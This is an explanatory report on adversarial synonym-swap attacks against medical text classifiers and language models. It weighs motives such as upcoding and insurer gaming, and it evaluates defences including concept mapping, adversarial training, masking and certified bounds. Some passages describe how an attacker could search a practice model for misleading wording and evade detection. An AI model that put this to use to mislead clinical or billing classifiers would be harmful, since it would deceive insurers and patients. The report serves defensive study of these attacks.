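$$p_j = \frac{h_j^{\,n}}{\sum_i h_i^{\,n}}.$$

A positive $n$ favours names far from the right answer, a negative $n$ favours close ones, and zero makes all names equally likely. In one question about a patient whose symptoms pointed to high blood pressure, a model answered correctly until "parathyroid hormone" replaced "creatine phosphokinase" among the wrong options.

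Language models with billions of parameters can therefore be misled by a change found through search, even when the description of the patient stays the same. But an attacker who writes a clinical note usually can't edit the list of labels, and the new option wasn't a synonym for the old one. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how easily someone could find a harmless-looking synonym that would mislead the model when used in the note itself.

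Comparisons between large and small models are uneven because the tasks differed. Brand names lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3 points, while synonyms for chemicals lowered BioBERT's score by about 17 points in Araujo and colleagues' test. GPT-4o was choosing between answers to exam questions, whereas BioBERT was marking names in abstracts, and every replaced name was one it had to find.

Alkaeed (2026) tested both kinds of model, including ClinicalBERT, BioBERT, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and concluded that both usually tolerated simple word changes but often failed when sentences were rearranged. Not all the synonyms were sound, though. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" is fine, but another example replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope". A fair comparison would run the same search on the same notes against a fine-tuned classifier and a current language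 model, using synonyms that clinicians had approved.

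## Who would gain from misleading text, and has it been seen in practice?

Searching for a misleading swap takes effort, so an attacker needs a motive. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2019 that US health care offers several, most of them financial, but wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack there. Since then, hospitals and insurers have automated more of their note writing, coding and claims review, and each side accuses the other of abusing the new tools. Those disputes are well documented, but they are not adversarial attacks.

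### The motives described in 2019

US doctors and hospitals send insurers billions of claims a year, and insurers use software to pick out suspicious ones. Doctors and hospitals want their claims approved, and some "upcode", which means billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Finlayson and colleagues worried that adversarial methods would let billing teams upcode on a larger scale without setting off the fraud detectors.

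Insurers want to pay less, and they might mislead a classifier to do so when they have to follow somebody else's rule. An insurer that runs its own model has little need to, because it can change the model or the threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) imagines a government guideline that obliges insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever an image classifier confirms that diabetes has damaged the patient's retina. An insurer could alter the images of mild cases so that the classifier misses the damage.

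A doctor might also mislead a classifier to help a patient. By 2019 some insurers were using risk scores to refuse opioid prescriptions, which is the setting of the lumbago example. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain a patient desperately needs OxyContin and knows the score will block the prescription. The doctor could enter billing codes or phrases that a program had selected to guarantee approval. This might help the patient, but only if the doctor is right and the score is wrong.

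Drug companies would have a motive to mislead an algorithm if regulators let it measure whether a treatment works. A company could alter the images or sensor readings it collects after treatment. The 2018 paper cites an estimate that the median cancer drug earns up to $1.67 billion within four years of approval. Finlayson and colleagues add that some companies might alter data to rescue a borderline result for a drug that could save lives.

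### A true code left out

The best real example in the 2019 article is advice on billing for metabolic syndrome, and it involved no computer search. Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of conditions, such as high blood pressure and high blood fats, that raise the risk of heart disease. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing for the separate conditions instead.

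Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the effect with two claims. The first, labelled "Denied", lists metabolic syndrome, heart disease and obesity. The second, labelled "Approved", replaces metabolic syndrome with high blood pressure, high cholesterol and high triglycerides. The example uses codes from ICD-9, which US hospitals used before ICD-10, so it is not current billing advice.

If the patient has all the listed conditions, every code in the second claim is true, but the doctor has left out another true code because of how the insurer would react to it. Finlayson and colleagues place this in a grey zone between fraud and good practice, since it helps patients get coverage and doctors get paid. The 2018 paper suggests that words could work the same way, each "individually truthful" but together bringing an unusually high payment.

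Finlayson told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that the ways doctors and hospitals already game billing could count as "proto-adversarial attacks". The phrase helps explain motives, but it covers both fraud and billing choices that involve no false statements.

### How the same word can get into a note

A doctor's note to an insurer might say "lumbago" because a program found that the word lowers the patient's risk score, because the doctor heard that it avoids trouble with the insurer, or because the doctor always uses that word.

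| How the word got there | Access to the model | Does the note misstate anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | Many answers from the model, or a similar model to practise on | Not if every swap keeps the meaning, which the program can't guarantee |
| Strategic wording | None, only knowledge of the rules or of past decisions | Sometimes nothing, sometimes enough to be fraud |
| Ordinary variation | None | Not on purpose, though the note may be incomplete or mistaken |

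The 2018 paper tested how well an attacker can do with access only to a model similar to the target. The researchers trained a second image classifier of the same design as the target, altered images until they fooled it, and then gave them to the target. The target's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0.01% on photographs of the retina, from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on photographs of moles. These results don't carry over directly to text, where an attacker has far fewer changes to choose from. A large hospital would at least have the data to train a similar model, since it keeps its own notes and the insurers' decisions on them.

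Strategic wording needs much less than a searched swap does. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026) describes how patients have begun to use AI to write appeals against refusals. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that demands an X-ray before it will pay for an MRI scan. If a state regulator has already overturned such a demand, an AI model can reuse the regulator's language in the next appeal. The patient needs only the earlier decision and doesn't have to say anything false. The appeal is meant to persuade whoever reads it, whereas a searched swap exploits a model's mistake.

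Omissions are part of the ordinary variation in clinical notes. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) points out that busy clinicians often omit long-standing conditions, understate how complex a decision was or skip details that the coding rules require. A short note is therefore not a sign of manipulation, and a longer one that brings a higher payment may just be more complete.

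A billing office that reuses whatever wording succeeded last time is slowly searching by hand for wording that works. Software could do the same much faster. If a company trained its note-writing tool on which claims insurers had paid, the tool might learn terms that mislead the insurers' models, even if no doctor intended it. The studies of such tools have not found this happening.

### Automated approval for back-pain treatment

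In January 2026, Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began a trial called WISeR that gives doctors a reason to care how software reads their notes. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors in six states now ask for approval before providing any of 13 services, including spinal injections for back pain, and that private companies use AI to assess the requests.

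The companies in Medicare's WISeR model gain from refusals because they receive a share of the savings when they turn down a request that doesn't meet Medicare's criteria, according to the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A clinician has to review every refusal, and the company loses its payment if the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. Companies that make inaccurate or late decisions also earn less, but only by 5% to 10%, according to EFF, a digital rights group that obtained about 1,000 pages of records by suing CMS.

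The same records show that two of the companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a man with severe back pain whose spinal injection WISeR refused on 4 March. WISeR approved it on 30 March, over seven weeks after the first application.

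These records describe delays and disputed refusals, not doctors altering notes to mislead the software. Testing wordings directly on the programme would also be slow. CMS lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like, but its target for each reply is 72 hours. At that pace, the 166 queries that TextFooler needed on average for short film reviews would take more than 16 months. Someone would more plausibly test wordings on a practice model and submit only the result.

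About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which handles requests in Ohio, warned CMS that its system was unfinished and would approve every request automatically until it was ready. During that period, misleading text may have been unnecessary for getting a request approved there.

### AI-written notes and the dispute over coding

AI scribes listen to a patient's appointment and draft the note. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million appointments with 1,565 doctors at one Californian health system. They compared changes in billing between doctors who adopted a scribe and doctors who didn't. Adopters billed for slightly more work per appointment and saw slightly more patients, which together added about $3,044 a year per doctor at Medicare's rates. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing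 tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports a larger gain of $1,004 a month per clinician at one health system.

Holmgren and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra billing reflected more care, more accurate coding or upcoding. They found that the share of claims with a refusal stayed the same. If the scribes' wording had been getting claims past insurers' software, refusals might have fallen, but the study didn't examine the wording.

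Insurers have looked for signs of upcoding in hospital claims. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, focusing on anaemia caused by blood loss around childbirth, a diagnosis that can raise the payment. At hospitals where the diagnosis had grown fastest, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system with especially fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

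The audit is the strongest evidence that some of the codes were wrong, but it covers only one system, which the insurer chose because its figures were extreme. The transfusion figures are less conclusive, since milder anaemia may need only iron. The fast-growing hospitals also started at about half the rate of the others (4.0% compared with 7.9%), so they may have under-recorded the condition before. Wennberg and colleagues link the growth to AI mainly because hospitals were adopting AI tools at the same time, and they make no finding about intent. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) cites a later analysis that put the added cost at $942 million through 2025.

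Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes the trend to older and sicker patients, simpler treatment moving out of hospital wards, changes in coding rules and more accurate records. It also accuses insurers of using automated rules to cut payments without reading the notes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky give the example of Cigna, an insurer that in October 2025 began automatically lowering many claims for complex appointments by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one.

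Insurers can also gain when patients look sicker, because under Medicare Advantage the government pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses. The American Hospital Association cites a government advisory body's 2025 estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these insurers. Some companies have business interests on both the insurer and hospital sides. Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealthcare CEO* reports that the group that owns UnitedHealthcare, a large insurer, also sells an AI coding tool that over 100 hospital systems use.

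None of this is adversarial text, which relies on a model reacting wrongly to a harmless change of wording. Adding a code for anaemia makes a new claim about the patient. If the patient meets the criteria, the higher payment may be correct. If not, the record is false and would also mislead a person who trusted it.

### Why an attack would be hard to find

In 2019 the Berkman Klein Center, the research centre where two of the *Science* article's authors worked, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". The more recent records, studies and news reports on WISeR, AI scribes and hospital coding describe no confirmed case of anyone altering clinical text with swaps found by searching for ones that mislead a classifier.

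Attackers may not have needed adversarial examples. Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to start with cruder methods and change only when those stopped working. For example, if an insurer demanded a photograph of a mole before paying for its removal, a fraudster would first send a picture of someone else's mole. An invisibly altered picture would be worth the trouble only after the insurer began checking whose mole it was. An honest doctor also has simpler options, such as appealing the insurer's decision.

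A successful attack could go unnoticed, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The note may be true and normally worded. If the doctor used the term that misleads the classifier when first writing the note, there is no earlier version to compare it with, and a stored fingerprint of the original would still match. Attackers might also choose borderline patients, as Finlayson and colleagues feared, which would make the attack even harder to spot.

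Approvals also tend to get less scrutiny than refusals. Under WISeR, a clinician has to review every refusal, but CMS describes no such rule for approvals. CMS does audit the companies' decisions, though an auditor who checks whether a patient met the criteria isn't testing whether a different word would have changed the result.

The clearest evidence of an attack would be a log of many nearly identical notes sent to the same model, but an attacker who tested wordings on a practice model would leave no such log with the insurer. A sudden change in a hospital's vocabulary would be weaker evidence, because a new AI scribe could cause it. To prove that the wording changed the decision, an investigator would have to run the original and reworded notes through the model that made it. Outsiders can rarely do this, and EFF notes that little is known about the AI systems that WISeR's companies use.

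## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A developer can replace clinical terms with standard codes before classification, change how the model learns, or check the note and its history. Some defences have made misleading swaps much less successful in tests. But most protect only against the kinds of swaps the developer planned for, and training a model to ignore differences in wording can make it miss changes that matter.

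### One code for every name

Concept mapping removes the choice of words before the classifier sees it. Software such as MetaMap, from the US National Library of Medicine, finds medical phrases in a note and matches each one to a UMLS concept. The classifier then reads concept codes instead of words, as one of the opioid-misuse classifiers described earlier did. If $g$ turns a note into codes and $h$ classifies the codes, the whole system is $F(x) = h(g(x))$, so

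$$g(x) = g(x') \quad \Rightarrow \quad F(x) = F(x').$$

No search can therefore find a misleading swap between two names that share a code.

The opioid-misuse comparison suggests that codes needn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't test any swaps. Synonym encoding, a similar method for everyday English, gives some idea of how much codes could help against them. It gives words with similar meanings the same code. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, report its results on film reviews. An attack that used WordNet synonyms cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy from 89.7% to 0.6%, but accuracy with synonym encoding fell only from 87.6% to 62.2%. On unaltered reviews, the defence lowered accuracy by about 2 points. The remaining damage from the attack probably came from WordNet synonyms that the encoding had given different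 codes.

A medical concept mapper can fail to protect a classifier when it misses a name or gives two synonyms separate codes, and an attacker can search for such cases. Merging more names under each code would leave fewer of these cases but could hide real differences. If a mapper put "alcohol abuse" and "alcohol dependence" under "alcohol use disorder", a billing model that saw only the codes couldn't tell which diagnosis to bill for. The mapper also has to record negation, because "chest pain" and "no chest pain" mention the same concept. Embeddings trained on UMLS names, such as SapBERT's, can handle names that no list contains, but they don't guarantee that two synonyms will get the same label.

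### Training on altered texts

In adversarial training, a developer runs attacks on the training texts, adds the altered versions with their original labels, and trains the model on the mixture. In *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) tested this with four medical models related to BERT on five tasks, including classifying sentences from PubMed abstracts. Before the extra training, word swaps lowered scores by 18.9 points on average and misspellings by 21. The training raised scores on altered text by 11.3 points, a little over half the loss.

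Scores on unaltered text also rose, by 2.4 points on average. Some of that gain may come from the extra training data, since it was largest on the task with the fewest training examples (675 sentence pairs) and smallest on the task with the most (190,000 sentences).

These models are now old, and Moradi and Samwald don't say whether they repeated the searches against the retrained models. If they reused the earlier altered texts, the results show that retraining fixed the weak points found in the original models, but not how easily a new search would find others.

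Some of the altered texts may also have had the wrong label. In one example, the model had to decide whether ECG and scan results supported the conclusion that a patient had an acute heart attack. When the alteration replaced "acute" with "severe", the model no longer classified the conclusion as supported. Moradi and Samwald count this as an error, but "acute" means sudden, and the test results don't clearly show that the heart attack was severe. Training on such examples would teach a model to accept conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

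Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, found a way to reduce the risk that an altered training note no longer fits its label. They used a BioBERT model to classify 3,140 medical notes into 18 specialties. Their program searched for misleading swaps in the training notes, but kept only the versions that lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer. These versions have moved less far towards another label than ones that change the answer, so their original label is more likely to still be correct.

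This change and a second one, which used statistics on how often nouns occur in each specialty, together raised accuracy on unaltered notes from 73.0% to 87.7%. Adding texts from completed TextFooler attacks instead lowered accuracy slightly, to 72.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to altered texts whose correct label had changed.

They then attacked 200 notes, changing at most a tenth of the words. TextFooler's success rate fell from 72.4% against the ordinary model to 26.2% against the improved one, while BERT-Attack's fell only from 76.4% to 53.6%. One likely reason is that the training swaps came from WordNet, whereas BERT-Attack picks words that fit the context. The results don't show how much of the protection came from the noun statistics.

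Adversarial training takes a lot of computing because it requires generating altered texts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, TextFooler queried the model about 1,207 times per note. Their own search needed about 241 queries, partly because it changed several words at a time.

### When a model learns to ignore too much

Training against synonym swaps reduces over-sensitivity but can increase under-sensitivity. Chen and colleagues showed this with SAFER, a training method that repeatedly replaces random words with close neighbours so that the model learns to give the same answer whichever neighbour appears. The table shows BERT's results on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

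| Training | Accuracy on unaltered text | Answer changed by a synonym attack | Answer kept after a word was replaced with its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T (adversarial training) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful, but it also made BERT miss about 6 more opposites in every 100, and RoBERTa about 11 more. BERT's accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed, so a developer who measured only accuracy and synonym attacks would have thought SAFER had almost no downside.

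The size of the trade-off depends on the method. A2T, which trains on the results of actual attacks, left the failure rate for opposites almost unchanged in this test. When BERT was used to detect duplicate questions, A2T lowered that rate from 44.9% to 36.3%, while SAFER raised it to 50.1%.

Part of the difference may come from SAFER's replacement words, which Chen and colleagues took from ordinary word embeddings. These embeddings often place opposites close together. If "severe" was among the neighbours of "mild", SAFER would have trained the model to treat the two alike. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

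Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of swap. For each text $x$, a program makes a version $x_s$ with synonyms and a version $x_o$ with an opposite. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, the model pays a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_o)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts and $m$ is a margin, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. Suppose that the synonym version is at a distance of 0.3 and the opposite at 0.1. The penalty is then $0.3 + 1 - 0.1 = 1.2$. If training moves the synonym version to 0.1 and the opposite to 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.3.

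Balanced training greatly reduced how often the classifier missed a change to the opposite meaning, but synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as they did with SAFER. A hospital would have to decide which error is worse for its task.

All these experiments used pairs of general English sentences. A clinical version would need swaps such as "atrial fibrillation" to "atrial flutter", and a clinician would have to check that each swap changed which label was correct for the task.

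### Hiding clinical names during training

A model can't learn to rely on a disease name that it never sees. Ming and colleagues tested this idea in May 2026 with a classifier that labels medical papers by study design or publication type, such as "randomised controlled trial" or "case report". They used 116,368 of their dataset's 166,192 articles for training and 33,205 for the final test.

The correct label depends on how researchers carried out a study, not on which disease or drug they studied. But in the ordinary model, topic words could outweigh "randomized". It missed one randomised trial of anaesthetics for cataract surgery, giving the correct label a probability of 0.452.

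Ming and colleagues tried two training methods, separately and together. One, masking, replaces the names of diseases, drugs, body parts and similar topics with general markers such as "disorder" or "chemical". They masked half the training articles and left the rest unchanged.

The other method, domain-adversarial training, adds a second classifier that tries to guess an article's topic from the main model's internal numbers. The main model learns to label the study design while making the topic hard to guess. If $\theta$ stands for the main model's shared weights, each training step changes them by

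$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \left( \frac{\partial L_{\text{design}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{topic}}}{\partial \theta} \right),$$

where $L$ measures the errors on each task, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages topic information. The minus sign before $\lambda$ pushes the model towards numbers that make the topic classifier fail. There were 53 topics, taken from PubMed's subject headings.

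To test the models, the researchers changed 30%, 50% or 100% of the eligible terms. One version replaced "colorectal cancer" with a synonym, "large intestine cancer". Another replaced it with a different disease, "Malignant neoplasm of dome of urinary bladder stage IV". The harshest test replaced every eligible term with a different concept and then added noise, such as random word deletions, insertions or swaps.

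| Training | F1 on unaltered text | F1 in the harshest test | Correct labels lost in the harshest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.41% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.55% |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.31% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.94% |

The combined method kept about a fifth of the labels that the ordinary model lost, without lowering F1 on unaltered text. Masking provided nearly all of that protection. Domain-adversarial training slightly improved F1 on unaltered text but took 19.8 hours instead of about 11.3.

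These percentages don't measure how often a synonym misleads the model. Replacing terms with synonyms alone did less harm than replacing them with different concepts at every level, and at 30% the four models performed similarly. The replacements also followed a fixed rule, so these aren't worst-case results.

The combined model also assigned more wrong labels on unaltered text, which can't be seen from the equal F1 scores. It found 69.1% of the true labels, up from 65.8%, but the share of its labels that were right fell from 67.7% to 65.2%. For every 100 true labels, it found about 3 more and added 5 or 6 more wrong ones. A model that assigns labels more freely does better on the count of lost labels, although the smaller drop in F1 shows that the gain was real.

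Hiding a topic during training also hurts the classifier when that topic is evidence for the correct label. The combined model missed a veterinary trial in pigs that the ordinary model had labelled correctly, probably because it had learned to disregard animals as a topic. Masking every training article instead of half lowered F1 to 0.661 on unaltered text and to 0.591 in the harshest test.

Masking terms has limited use on clinical notes. An opioid-risk model that saw only the marker "disorder" in place of "back pain" and "alcohol abuse" would lose much of the evidence it needs. The method suits tasks in which the hidden terms shouldn't affect the answer.

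### Guarantees for a list of swaps

A certified defence proves that no permitted combination of swaps can change a model's label. If $S(x)$ contains every permitted version of a note $x$, the guarantee is

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } S(x).$$

Suppose that a developer of the invented opioid-risk classifier from earlier allows "lumbago" to replace "back pain" and "alcohol misuse" to replace "alcohol abuse". The classifier gives "alcohol misuse" a weight of 1.2 and labels a note "high" if the note's score is at least 0.

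| Terms in the note | Score | Label | On the permitted list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "back pain", "alcohol abuse" | 1.3 | High | Yes |
| "lumbago", "alcohol abuse" | 0.6 | High | Yes |
| "back pain", "alcohol misuse" | 1.0 | High | Yes |
| "lumbago", "alcohol misuse" | 0.3 | High | Yes |
| "lumbago", "alcohol dependence" | −0.6 | Low | No |

The guarantee holds for all four permitted versions, but "alcohol dependence" isn't on the list and still changes the label.

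A note with 20 terms and four possible names for each has over a trillion versions, too many to check one by one. If a classifier simply adds up a weight for each term, a developer can find the lowest possible score by taking the lowest weight among each term's names. Neural networks need a more complicated calculation.

Bouri and Saoud use a growth bound matrix, $M$. Each entry $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit on how fast output $i$ can change as input number $j$ changes. If a swap moves the input numbers by $\delta$, then

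$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij} \, |\delta_j|.$$

Suppose a swap moves two input numbers by 0.1 and 0.4, and their limits are 2 and 0.5. The output can then change by at most $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. If the score was 0.6 above the threshold, the swap cannot change the label. If it was 0.3 above, the calculation cannot rule out a change, although the label might still stay the same. Training can reduce the entries of $M$ so that more labels can be proved safe.

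A network trained this way scored 90.2% on unaltered film reviews and 76.3% under the WordNet attack that had reduced the ordinary classifier to 0.6%. For one type of network, each training pass through the data took 25 seconds, compared with almost 5 minutes for an older certified method.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method to curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes. Their formula adds a second term:

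$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij} |\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{j,k} T_{ijk} |\delta_j| |\delta_k|,$$

where $T$ limits the curvature. They describe the result as a tighter guarantee, but this formula can't provide one. As they define it, $M$ already limits the slope for every permitted input, so the first sum is enough, and adding a term that can't be negative never lowers the limit. Any benefit must come from training the model to have less curvature.

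The reported gain from the newer method is also doubtful. On a set of questions sorted by topic, Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% accuracy under one attack, compared with 67.3% for the 2025 method. But they attacked only the texts that the model had first labelled correctly, which were 63.3% of the total, so the model labelled about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The 2025 paper describes its test texts as a random sample, with no such restriction. If its figure covers all of them, the newer method did about 10 points worse.

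Both papers call some of their results "certified robust accuracy", although the figures come from running attacks, which can miss misleading versions that exist. A certified figure would be the share of texts for which the calculation proves that no permitted swap can change the label.

A guarantee also depends on its list of permitted replacements. Both papers allow up to eight replacements for each word, chosen by the distance between word embeddings. Such a list can omit medical synonyms and include words that mean something else. If "hypotension" were a permitted replacement for "hypertension", the guarantee would require the model to classify a text the same way whichever word it contained. Both methods also require the number of words to stay the same, so they couldn't cover a swap from "back pain" to "lumbago" unless software first joined "back pain" into a single unit.

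In *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) remove the direction in which a text's token embeddings vary most, on the theory that attacks exploit such directions. They report better resistance to attacks on eight datasets, with similar accuracy on unaltered text. The method does not require generating altered texts, but it does not guarantee resistance, and the tests used general English rather than clinical text.

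### Checking the note and the record

Input checks are meant to repair or reject an altered note before the classifier uses it. A spell-checker can correct "clpazoine" to "clozapine", but it won't change "lumbago", which is spelled correctly. Wang and colleagues describe other defences that replace words in the input with synonyms to cancel an attack's effect. These defences work less well when the defender doesn't know which words attackers will use, and the replacements could introduce new errors into a clinical note.

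A related method classifies many randomly reworded copies of a note and takes the most common label. A single carefully chosen term then has less effect on the result, because many copies no longer contain it. Using 100 copies takes about 100 times as much computing for every note classified.

An insurer can also make the search harder by limiting how often someone may resubmit a note and by hiding the classifier's probabilities, but an attacker could still run the search on a practice model.

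Checks on the record compare the submitted note with the one the doctor saved. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a "fingerprint" of medical data when someone first captures it. The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the data, and changing even one letter of a note would almost certainly change the code. An insurer or regulator could recompute the code from the data it received and compare the two. If someone had changed "back pain" to "lumbago" in the note after the doctor saved it, the codes would not match.

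The fingerprint can't catch wording that a doctor or an AI scribe chose before the note was saved, because the program computes the fingerprint from a note that already contains that wording. A doctor's honest correction would change the fingerprint, so the system would also need a record of who made each change and why.

Fingerprints would require hospitals and insurers to agree on a common system. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that five companies supplied about half of the US market for electronic records and hundreds supplied the rest. They also noted that these companies had no shared way to verify that a message was intact. Hospital software is also slow and expensive to change. Finlayson and colleagues cite estimates that moving from ICD-9 to ICD-10 cost major health centres up to $20 million each and could take up to 15 years.

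### How to test a defence

A hospital could start with a few hundred real notes that the classifier will have to label. Each note would need some swaps that keep the correct label and others that change it. Several clinicians would have to agree on each label, and none should see two versions of the same note.

The hospital should report results separately for random swaps (the average case) and searched swaps (the worst case). These invented results show why both kinds of test need both kinds of swap.

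| Result | Ordinary model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered notes | 90% | 89% |
| Wrongly changed its answer, random swaps | 6% | 2% |
| Wrongly changed its answer, searched swaps | 48% | 15% |
| Wrongly kept its answer, random swaps | 20% | 32% |
| Wrongly kept its answer, searched swaps | 45% | 70% |

The last two rows show that the defended model misses far more real changes in a patient's condition. Many studies report only the measures in the first three rows, where the defended model looks much better.

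Any result that depends on searching for misleading texts needs a new search against the model being tested, because texts that fooled the ordinary model may not reveal the defended model's weak points. The swaps should also include terms that the developer didn't use in training or put on a permitted list. In a test of 200 notes, a model with a true error rate of 10% could easily have a measured rate between 6% and 14%, so a small difference between two defences may be due to chance.
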